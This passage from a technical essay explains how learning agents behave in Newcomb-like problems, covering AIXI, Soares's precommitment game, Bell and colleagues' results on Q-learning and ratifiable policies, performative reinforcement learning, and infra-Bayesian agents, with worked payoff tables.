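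A common alternative, Solomonoff normalisation, excludes the programs that have stopped and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. If AIXI considered only the two stopping programs, one-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, whatever the programs' relative weights. This is evidential evaluation, because taking one box removes the program in which the box is empty. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff would no longer change the choice, because it would lower both values equally. But the ordinary programs would still be in the average, so the stopping clause would still have to be short. An AIXI that normalised this way would also no longer follow Hutter's formula.

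Playing the game doesn't correct a false belief in the stopping clause. Martin and colleagues show that as AIXI continues to receive percepts, its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows falls to zero, but its estimate for other actions may stay high. If AIXI takes both boxes and receives $1,000, it can rule out the program that would have stopped at that point. But it can't rule out "Empty, stops if the agent takes one", which predicted the $1,000, so it still considers it possible that one-boxing would have led to its death.

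### A trader that inspects the agent's code

In the single Newcomb game, AIXI could learn more if it played again. But in the precommitment game, which the AI researcher Nate Soares devised in 2014, AIXI's actions make no difference to the outcome that matters, however many times it plays.

The game lasts five steps on a simulated grid with two cells. The agent controls a robot that starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. A second robot, the trader, waits in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The agent's final score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying. The trader will drop its $100 on the third step if it can verify that the agent will drop its $1 at the same time. It checks this by reading the first eight registers, or storage slots, of the agent's machine, without simulating the agent. These registers must contain a program, in a prescribed form,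 that issues the drop command and then waits until the step is over. An agent that meets the condition can pick up the $100 on the fourth step and carry it to the left cell on the fifth. Soares wrote a very small fixed program that does this every time.

He then asked how AIXItl would fare. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs with a length of at most l and a computing time of at most t per step. Hutter had described it as superior to any other agent with the same limits, but a commenter noted that the result covers only agents whose performance has a formal proof.

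Suppose AIXItl runs on the robot's machine, reads percepts from an input register and writes commands such as "move right", "lift" and "drop" to an output register. None of these commands changes the registers that contain AIXItl's program, so the trader finds the same unsuitable code at every inspection and refuses to trade. The trader would refuse even if AIXItl dropped its cargo on the third step of every game, because it checks the program's code and not AIXItl's usual behavior. The result would be the same if the uncomputable AIXI controlled the robot.

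Repeating the game doesn't help AIXItl, because it has no false belief to correct. It correctly predicts that no sequence of commands will earn the $100. It could learn from the trader's code that a robot with the right registers would get the trade, but its hypotheses map commands to percepts, and no command produces those registers. In the single Newcomb game, AIXI at least had a hypothesis that would have led it to take one box. In this game, even a perfectly accurate environment program gives AIXItl no reason to act differently.

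Several commenters blamed the wiring. They said any robot needs a component that turns the agent's output into physical action, and a bad one will defeat any agent, however intelligent. They thought someone could connect AIXItl's output to the registers and it would still be AIXItl. Soares replied that it would be AIXItl only until its first rewrite. The results about AIXItl apply only if the same program chooses every later action, and they do not guarantee that its replacement would have a model of the environment. Another commenter expected such an agent to damage itself while experimenting, long before it learned which changes were useful. He pointed out that the small fixed program wins because its designer already knew the rules.

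A more careful proposal was to run AIXItl inside a virtual machine and treat each of its outputs as a complete new program for the robot. The robot would save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program and then reload the backup. To guarantee the reload, the new programs would have to be written in a language in which every program finishes, and they could not have access to the backup. AIXItl could then submit the code the trader wants to see and regain control afterwards. This seems a fair answer to the claim that AIXItl can never change the code on its robot, but it relies on the designer foreseeing the need. The proposer also conceded that AIXItl would have no control over the backup, and that a trader might require the register holding the backup to be empty.

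Others thought the demand unreasonable, since humans cannot rewrite their brains to satisfy a suspicious trading partner either. Soares did not dispute this, but said an ideal agent should be able to win the game. He also agreed that an AIXItl outside the grid could write a winning program for the robot. He objected only to the claim that AIXItl remains the best agent of its size when it is part of the world it acts on.

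A trader that reads registers is a contrived opponent, so Soares gave a second example in which the opponent needs only a thermometer. The agent can cooperate or exploit, but finding out how to exploit takes a long computation, which produces heat. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If the agent exploits a cooperating opponent, it gets 3 and the opponent gets nothing. If the opponent defects, both get 1. A cautious opponent defects whenever the agent's machine heats up. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every action, even cooperation, and cannot choose not to, so it gets 1 where an agent that cooperated without heating up would get 2. One commenter suggested that constant heat might be an advantage, because if the agent always runs hot and usually cooperates, its temperature carries no information and the opponent does better to ignore it. Soares answered that this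 would not work against an opponent that has credibly committed to defecting against a hot machine.

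## Q-learning against a predictor that reads the policy

The trader in the precommitment game inspects code that AIXItl's actions never change. A predictor can also read the agent's policy, which a learning agent changes constantly. Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the reward of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. They show that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy in Newcomb's problem, it settles on taking both boxes, although always taking one box would earn twice as much.

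### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues call their model a Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, it has a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor γ, a function for the probabilities of the next state and a function for the reward. But both functions depend on the agent's policy π as well as on the state and the action. They are also defined for actions that the policy never takes, so the model specifies what two-boxing would earn an agent that always one-boxes.

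The environment may respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that the other players choose their best response. Bell and colleagues allow this because they want the model to cover human drivers, who often misjudge small risks of a serious crash. Most of their results assume continuity, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the environment's probabilities. They consider this realistic because even a predictor that cannot work out the agent's exact action probabilities from the source code can estimate them by running the code many times. Its response will then vary smoothly with the policy.

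In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use a similar model, in which the environment simulates the agent and responds to what the agent would do. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments, because doing well usually requires paying attention to whatever the environment responds to.

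Q-learning, the standard method that Bell and colleagues analyse, has no such self-reflection. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its estimate of the future reward. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the latest evidence, which is the reward r just received plus the value of the best next action, discounted by γ. Newcomb's problem has one state and only the current round's reward counts, so γ is 0 and the evidence is r. If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, the entry is the average of all the rewards that action has earned. The table does not record which policy the agent was following when it earned each reward.

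The agent also needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another action at random. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly among the actions when β is high and nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate when β is low. Bell and colleagues let ε or β fall towards zero, so that the agent explores less as it learns.

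### Comparing actions and comparing policies

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor is again one that knows only the agent's probability p of one-boxing, so the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. The average for the policy as a whole is

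p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability p of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, yet the policy's average reward rises with p, the probability of one-boxing. Suppose a softmax agent starts at p = 0.5. Its estimates approach 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. When p has fallen to 0.1, one-boxing earns 1 and two-boxing earns 6, so p keeps falling. The agent moves towards the higher-earning action at each step, but it ends with p close to 0 and a reward of about 5 per round, down from 7.5.

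### What a pooled record shows

If the agent's policy has changed over time, its record contains evidence that the rewards depend on the policy. In an invented example with the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, an agent plays 100 rounds at p = 0.9 and then 100 at p = 0.1, and the results match the expected averages exactly.

| Rounds | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
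| 100 at p = 0.9 | 90 rounds, average 9 | 10 rounds, average 14 | 9.5 |
| 100 at p = 0.1 | 10 rounds, average 1 | 90 rounds, average 6 | 5.5 |
| All 200 | 100 rounds, average 8.2 | 100 rounds, average 6.8 | 7.5 |

Two-boxing is 5 better within each half, but one-boxing is 1.4 better in the pooled record. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because 90 of the 100 one-boxing rounds fell in the half when the box was usually full, while 90 of the 100 two-boxing rounds fell in the half when it was usually empty.

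The pooled averages favour the better policy in this example, but they are not a reliable guide to it. If the two halves had used p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the pooled averages would have been swapped, with 6.8 for one-boxing and 8.2 for two-boxing. The predictor and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the agent's past behaviour differs. With two equal halves placed symmetrically around 0.5, the pooled averages favour one-boxing only if p is above about 0.85 in one half and below about 0.15 in the other.

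An agent that records p for each round can make both comparisons. It can see that two-boxing earns 5 more under either policy, and that the policy with p = 0.9 earns 4 more per round than the policy with p = 0.1. A history of actions and percepts does not include p, so the agent would have to work it out from its own program or estimate it from how often it took each action. Even then, the record would not prove that the policy caused the difference of 4, because the box might have been full more often in the first 100 rounds for reasons unrelated to the agent. Switching between the two policies at random times would make such a coincidence unlikely.

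A Q-learner with a learning rate of 1/n keeps only the pooled averages, so after these 200 rounds it would prefer one-boxing. But if it then one-boxed most of the time, its occasional trials of two-boxing would earn close to 15 and pull up the average for two-boxing. If the agent stays with one policy and keeps exploring, rounds under that policy eventually outweigh the earlier ones, and its estimates approach the figures in a single row of the first table.

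### Where a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. The name comes from ratificationists in decision theory, who think it is irrational to decide on an act if some other act has a higher expected utility once the agent has decided. Philosophers often use causal concepts to separate the decision from the act. In a Newcomblike decision process, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the act.

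The main theorem in "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" has two conditions. The agent must be greedy in the limit, which means that the probability of its taking an action with an estimated reward clearly below the highest estimate goes to zero. Its estimates must also be accurate in the limit, which means that if its policy converges, the estimates converge to the true expected rewards under the final policy. If both conditions hold and the policy converges, the final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often.

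The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final policy still took some action that earned 2 less than the best one. The agent's estimates become accurate, so it would eventually rate this action at least 1 below the best. The agent also becomes greedy, so its probability of taking the action would shrink to zero, and the final policy would not take it.

Q-learning satisfies the accuracy condition in any continuous Newcomblike decision process if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the agent overcome any early error, and the finite sum of squares ensures that random variation averages out. A rate of 1/n meets both requirements.

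In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, because any other policy sometimes takes one box and earns 5 less in that round than it could have. A convergent agent therefore ends up with 5 per round instead of the 10 it would get by always taking one box. The loss can be much larger. In another example, the policy takes the first of two actions with probability p, and both actions carry a penalty of 100 × (p − 0.5)². The first action also earns an extra 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5 per round. But for any given p, the first action earns 1 more than the second, so a convergent agent always takes it and earns −24 per round.

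A ratifiable policy can perform well or badly. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game with an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. A policy is ratifiable in a symmetric game like this exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither would gain by changing alone. The ratifiable policies here are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. An agent that settles on always choosing b earns half of what it could, and when it explores a, it still finds that b is better, because the opponent nearly always plays b.

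Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. For each policy, they hold the environment's response to it fixed and look for the policies that would then be optimal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one policy is optimal in the environment it produces.

Without endless exploration, the theorem has a weaker conclusion. The estimates need to be accurate only for actions the agent takes infinitely often, and the final policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions it takes earn the same. Every policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. An agent that stops exploring early might therefore one-box forever, but only because it lacks accurate information about two-boxing, and it could just as easily two-box forever.

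### Learners that never settle

An agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, a traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the traveller's policy and waits in each city with the same probability that the traveller will be there. The reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If x is the probability of fleeing, the expected reward is 20x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5, where it is 5. This even mix is also the only ratifiable policy, because under any other mix the city that the traveller is less likely to choose is safer.

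An ε-greedy agent cannot converge to an even mix because it always favours one action, so it keeps switching between cities. Suppose it spends half of its rounds in each. Someone who saw only these choices could not distinguish it from an agent that flips a fair coin. But the coin-flipper survives half the time, while the ε-greedy agent almost always dies because Death can read which city it currently favours.

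Bell and colleagues prove that if the long-run frequencies of such an agent's actions converge, all the actions with a positive frequency must earn the same when the agent plays them all the time. In Death in Damascus, always choosing either city earns 0, so an even split is possible. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the frequencies can converge only if one action takes up almost all rounds.

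These results do not rule out that this action is one-boxing. Bell and colleagues do not work through the case, but it could happen with their payoffs. Suppose an ε-greedy agent that learns by plain averages has mostly one-boxed, so its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. When it occasionally tries two-boxing, the box is full and it earns 15, so its estimate for two-boxing climbs past 10. The agent now prefers two-boxing, so the predictor empties the box and the agent earns 5 in each of the next round or two. The estimate falls back below 10, and the agent returns to one-boxing. The average for two-boxing stays near 10 only if about half of the two-boxing rounds earn 15 and half earn 5, so the agent prefers two-boxing only about as often as it tries it at random. Both become rare as exploration fades.

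Such an agent takes one box in nearly every round and earns close to 10, but its policy never converges, so the main theorem does not apply to it. It does well because its average for two-boxing combines rounds played under opposite policies, as in the pooled record. An agent that begins by two-boxing never changes its preferred action, because whenever it tries one-boxing, the box is empty and it earns nothing.

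Softmax agents can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. If the agent flees to Aleppo with probability x, fleeing earns 10 − 5x on average and staying earns 10x. The two are equal at x = 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3. This policy also earns the highest average, about 6.7. The asymmetry makes learning detectable, because a softmax agent at a high temperature mixes evenly whatever it has learned.

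In these simulations the temperature in round n was n to the power −c, so a larger c meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as convergent if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. An agent stuck on always fleeing would have an estimate of about 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of c in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each value in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where they had noticed a kink in the success rate. The agents converged reliably when the cooling was slow enough.

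Lowering the temperature slowly does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which they prove that a softmax agent with a falling temperature almost surely never converges, provided that it explores forever and uses the same learning rate for every action. The game's only ratifiable policy is an even mix. Each action earns an amount equal to the probability of the next action in a cycle. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability, and near the even mix this bonus is at least four times that probability. If the most likely action is 0.01 more likely than the least likely one, the bonus favours it by at least 0.04, and the rest of the reward can offset this by at most 0.01. The agent therefore learns to take its most likely action even more often and moves away from the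 even mix.

They suspect that the same happens in a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that draws its move from the agent's own policy, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A softmax agent did not settle in any of five runs. In five runs of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01, the favourite action kept changing and each phase lasted longer than the one before, so even the action frequencies seemed not to converge. They have not proved non-convergence for either agent. Failing to converge is not necessarily bad here, because the even mix, the only ratifiable policy, earns −3 per round, while an agent that nearly always plays its current favourite mostly draws and earns close to 0.

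### Policy gradients and later results

Bell and colleagues left open what happens with policy-gradient and model-based learners. A policy-gradient learner doesn't have to choose the action with the highest estimate; it adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that appears to raise the expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, if the probability that the box is full stays fixed, raising p, the probability of one-boxing, changes the expected reward at a rate of −5, so the ordinary gradient also leads to two-boxing. But raising p also makes the box full more often, which adds 10 to that rate. The full gradient is +5, and following it leads to one-boxing.

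Most work on this question now goes under the name "performative reinforcement learning", which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, which makes it the counterpart of a ratifiable policy. A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the environment it produces. They study repeated retraining, in which a developer repeatedly deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, and finds the best policy for the new environment. They prove that this process converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a strong enough penalty on extreme policies. Small gradient steps also lead to a stable policy. Without the penalty, retraining in Newcomb's problem would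 reach two-boxing after one step and stay there.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing parts of the gradient for the general case, with one term for how rewards change with the policy and another for how transitions change. In the paper's experiments, an algorithm that included both terms earned considerably more than two algorithms that aim for stability. The theoretical guarantee is looser, since for one common class of models it places the algorithm only within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, which is as much as an agent could earn in total by receiving a reward of 1 at every step. The extra terms require information that rounds played under a single policy do not contain. In Newcomb's problem, a learner can therefore find the +10 only by varying p or by starting with a model of how the predictor responds.

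Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption of continuity and studies the whole collection of policies a learner uses over time. He calls the collection stable if no single alternative policy would have earned more on average in the environments those policies produced. In a process with one state, a suitable learning algorithm achieves this however abruptly the environment responds. With several states, the same guarantee holds only for a weaker, local form of stability, which weights an improvement in each state by how often the current policies reach that state.

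This kind of stability still favours two-boxing. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p, but always taking both boxes in the environment that policy produced would have earned 5 + 10p. The shortfall is five times the average probability of one-boxing, so it disappears only if the agent never one-boxes. By this standard, the ε-greedy agent that earns close to 10 a round is doing badly. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) does not compare the agent's rewards with those of options it did not take, and its learners generally act as evidential decision theory recommends in problems of this kind.

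There is some evidence that training has a similar effect on language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an initial demonstration of this in Kimi K2.6. Redwood Research's *reward seekers will probably behave* argues that a model which cares only about reward in its current episode will probably come to follow causal decision theory. A model that gave up some of this reward because its choice was evidence of cooperation in other episodes would score lower in the current one, so training would discourage doing so. The argument is about how models are likely to generalise, and it assumes that training rewards each episode separately.

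Two recent approaches reach the better policy by comparing policies instead of actions. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, make small changes to whole policies and measure the resulting rewards. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calculates what each candidate policy would earn. When the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the best policy is to take only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent does this. But its programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn in this experiment.

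## Learners that score whole policies

Q-learning ends up two-boxing because the predictor responds to the agent's policy, while the agent averages rewards for each action. An obvious remedy is to average rewards for each policy instead. The agent follows one policy for a block of rounds, records its average reward, repeats this for the other policies, and then adopts the one with the highest average.

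### A grid of policies

In this example, the predictor knows only p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, a policy earns 5 + 5p per round on average. The agent tries five values of p for 100 rounds each. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the average payoff over 100 rounds and the expected payoff per round.

| Probability p of one-boxing | Expected average | Standard error |
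|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 8.75 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The agent will almost certainly settle on always taking one box. For p = 0.75 to look better, the average payoff in its block would have to be 1.25 above expectation, which happens in roughly one trial out of 200. The agent earns about 3,750 over the 500 rounds, compared with 2,500 for two-boxing and 5,000 for one-boxing in every round.

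Each policy has a fixed reward distribution, so this agent in effect faces an ordinary bandit problem. Unlike a Q-learner, it never compares the average rewards of the two actions. It also has no hypothesis about a predictor, and its table would look the same if p controlled the box through a wire.

A learner that scores a grid of policies can only find policies on that grid. In Death in Damascus, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, so an agent that tried only those two would never discover that an even mix earns 5. Grids also grow quickly, and ten states with five possible probabilities in each give almost ten million policies to try. Bell and colleagues mention that an agent could instead learn a function that predicts the expected reward from the policy itself, so that results for one policy inform the estimates for similar ones. They think this would avoid the problems of Q-learning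 in principle, but they leave open how practical it is.

### What the predictor has to respond to

The agent credits each block's rewards to the policy it followed in that block, which is a mistake if the predictor is still responding to an earlier policy. Suppose the agent tries its policies in random order and the predictor takes some time to adjust to each change. Raising p loses the agent 5 per unit of p in every round, because it takes the transparent box less often. It gains 10 per unit of p only in the rounds after the predictor has adjusted, when the opaque box is filled more often. One-boxing therefore scores higher only if the predictor adjusts before the middle of the block. If the predictor always lags a whole block behind, the agent will choose two-boxing.

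*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies environments that depend on their previous state as well as on the current policy. One method it covers deploys the same policy several times before changing it. If each deployment halves the influence of the earlier state, about 3% of that influence remains after five deployments.

Longer blocks don't help if the predictor reads the agent's learning program and forecasts the policy the agent will eventually settle on. The box is then full equally often in every block, so the blocks with more two-boxing earn more and the agent settles on two-boxing. The predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty from the start. The agent is in much the same position as AIXItl with the trader, because nothing it varies changes the prediction.

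Finally, the agent needs to play many times. If it plays only once, it has no blocks to compare and could rely only on other players' records, if it had reason to think the predictor treats all players alike.

### Evolution and the law of effect

In a population, policies can be compared without any individual keeping a record. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, randomly match players from two populations, "predictors" and "predictees". A predictor can see the predictee's type and uses it to forecast the choice. One type of predictee calculates expected utilities with the Backtracking Principle, which takes the player's own predictability into account, and takes one box. The other type uses the Disconnection Principle, which ignores predictability, and takes both. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the backtrackers, provided the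 predictors can predict. They include an explicit causal analysis to prove that the result doesn't depend on unusual causal assumptions.

Such a process could be fast. Suppose one-boxers earn 10, two-boxers earn 5, and players have offspring in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers then doubles every generation, so one-boxers who start as 1% of the population become the majority after seven generations. But the predictors have to detect the type that actually determines the choice. A mutant that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would earn 15 and spread at the expense of both types.

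*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a single agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems. The agent follows the "law of effect", which means that it repeats choices that were followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. Oesterheld shows that this procedure results in evidential decision theory and calls the proof trivial. The average reward that has followed a choice estimates its score under evidential evaluation. One attraction of the procedure is that it doesn't need counterfactuals, which nobody can test, such as what a one-boxer would have received by taking both boxes.

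A Q-learner also repeats what has worked well, yet it ends up two-boxing. Bell and colleagues attribute the difference to what each learner assigns values to. The learner in the earlier work assigns values to whatever it chooses, while their agents choose policies but assign values to actions. Average rewards for the two actions are enough only if the predictor forecasts each action instead of the policy.

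What an agent learns also depends on which rounds it treats as similar. In the XOR blackmail problem, an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding 5 if and only if the house has termites and the owner would refuse to pay, or the house has no termites and the owner would pay. Termites occur in 10% of rounds and cost 100. Suppose an owner has tried both responses and looks only at the rounds with a letter. Paying cost 5 in those rounds and refusing cost 100, because a refuser gets the letter only when there are termites, so this owner learns to pay. An owner who scores whole policies learns to refuse, because over all rounds refusing costs 10 on average and paying costs 14.5 (10 for termites and 4.5 for the letters that arrive in the other 90% of rounds). Both owners do what has worked well, but the first ignores the rounds without letters, in which a refuser saves money.

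The recorded rewards must also reflect what the agent actually earned. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) models an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. In one example, the predictor is right 90% of the time and the payoff goes into a hidden investment, so the overseer has to estimate the payoff from the agent's choice. An overseer who uses evidential evaluation scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, while one who uses causal evaluation scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. The paper assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and does not discuss learning. But if the causal overseer kept a fixed estimate of the chance that the box was full, a learner rewarded with that overseer's scores would settle on two-boxing, however it organised its records.

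### Retraining a deployed policy

Performative reinforcement learning deals with the same kind of dependence in products that companies deploy and update. Bell and colleagues mention recommendation systems as an example. A user may want to watch a cat video but avoid it for fear of getting only cat videos afterwards, so a recommendation's success depends on the system's general policy as well as the video.

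Repeated retraining, the usual method in this field, optimises each version of the policy against the environment's response to the previous version. It does not compare the rewards the versions earned when deployed. In Newcomb's problem it therefore stops at two-boxing, a stable policy that earns 5, while the optimal policy earns 10.

A penalty on extreme policies, like the one Mandal and colleagues use, narrows this gap but does not close it. Suppose the developer subtracts (λ/2) × (p² + (1 − p)²) from the expected reward when looking for the best policy, where λ sets the penalty's strength. For λ of 5 or more, the search always returns p = 1/2 − 5/(2λ), whichever version produced the data. With λ = 10, p is 0.25 and the stable policy earns 6.25. A stronger penalty moves p closer to 0.5, but the stable policy always earns less than 7.5, the limit it approaches.

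A developer who logged the average reward of each deployed version would have the grid learner's table and could pick the best version. Chen and Huang nevertheless noted in 2025 that all existing work in the field aimed at stable policies. Their own approach makes small changes to a policy, which avoids an exhaustive grid, but small differences in reward take a long time to measure. In Newcomb's problem, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.5 to the average reward per round, and the agent would have to play each policy for about 1,000 rounds before this difference was twice its standard error.

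Small changes in p can also mislead a learner if the predictor responds abruptly. If the predictor fills the box only when p is above 0.9, every small increase in p near 0.5 lowers the reward, so an agent that follows the local slope will move towards two-boxing. The grid learner still finds that p = 1 earns 10, because it has tried that value.

### Ranking policies by their worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent also compares whole policies, but it calculates their scores from hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to match exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no weights to indicate which is more likely. The agent scores a policy by the lowest expected reward it would get under any distribution in the set, and follows the policy with the highest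 score.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Manish Aryal and colleagues, implements such an agent for small problems. In one experiment, one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows only these ranges and that the probabilities may change at every step. It always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even after a long run of better results from the first machine, because an adversary might be setting the odds.

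In the Newcomb experiment of Aryal and colleagues, one-boxing pays 10 or 0, and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

f = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

With α = 1 this equals p, and with α = 0.5 it is 0.5 whatever the agent's policy. The agent receives 10 whenever the box is full and another 1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its policy earns

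10f + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11).

The result increases with p if 20α > 11, that is, if α is above 0.55. The best policy is then to always one-box, which earns 10α. Below 0.55, the best policy is to always two-box, which earns 11 − 10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. For other stakes, the threshold is one half plus the ratio of the smaller prize to twice the larger one.

The agent knew the payoffs and α in advance, so its success shows only that it chooses well when given a correct model. Any agent that maximised the formula above would have done the same. An evidential agent also takes one box here, though Aryal and colleagues warn that such an agent can go wrong in similar problems.

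The worst case would matter if the agent did not know the accuracy. Suppose its hypothesis is the set of all accuracies from 0.5 to 0.9. Always one-boxing guarantees only 5, and always two-boxing only 2. An even mix earns 5.5 at every accuracy, so the infra-Bayesian agent will toss a coin each round. If the true accuracy is 0.9, it earns 3.5 less per round than it would by one-boxing. A grid learner would find the better policy by trying it. An infra-Bayesian agent could learn it too, but only if it treated different accuracies as separate hypotheses, each with its own weight.

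The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in another experiment, which involves no predictor. It has to find out which of two slot machines pays out more often, but in "risky" worlds the better machine sometimes costs the player 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured each agent's regret, its total shortfall compared with the best policy. A Bayesian agent that initially assumed 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610 when 99% were, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 1% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4, while the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6.

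### Policy dependence as a set of ordinary environments

Aryal and colleagues wrote the dependence on p directly into the agent's model. Kosoy and Appel's theory can also express it through a set of ordinary environments, in which the content of the box does not depend on what the agent does. The set contains one environment for each forecast the predictor might have made. In each environment, the box's content matches the forecast, but an agent that acts against the forecast receives an infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana.

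| Environment | Pay for one box | Pay for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one box, opaque box full | 10 | Nirvana |
| Predictor expected both boxes, opaque box empty | Nirvana | 1 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1 |

Nirvana does not give the agent an incentive to prove the predictor wrong, because the agent scores each action by the worst environment for that action, and an environment that leads to Nirvana is never the worst. Each action therefore gets the score it would get if the forecast were right, and the agent takes one box. This choice does not depend on program lengths or on the reward scale, unlike AIXI's choice when AIXI considers programs that stop after a wrong forecast.

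This construction requires a deterministic agent, since an agent that tossed a coin would have some chance of Nirvana in both environments. It can still cover a predictor that knows only the coin's probability p, if the agent's action is to choose p and the coin toss is part of the environment.

A list of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting has a shortfall from the best achievable score that shrinks to zero under every hypothesis as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. In the theory, an agent will learn any learnable list if it gives each hypothesis a positive weight and maximises the weighted average of the worst-case scores. Its weighted average is at least as high as that of the way of acting that learns the list, so its weighted shortfall is no larger and must also shrink to zero. Since every weight is positive, the shortfall must then shrink to zero under each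 hypothesis. In a long series of Newcomb games, the agent will therefore come to take one box nearly every time if its list is learnable and contains the right hypothesis. A list may not be learnable if one wrong action can do permanent damage, as in the environments with hell that Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI.

The right hypothesis can be incomplete. In the termite problem, it could cover only how often termites come (10% of rounds, whatever the owner does) and not when letters arrive. Under this hypothesis, refusing to pay guarantees an average cost of at most 10, so the agent will learn to do at least that well. The rival hypothesis that paying after a letter prevents termites also fits everything the owner could observe. But it doesn't cover rounds without letters, so its worst case is a cost of 100 in every round under any policy, and it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

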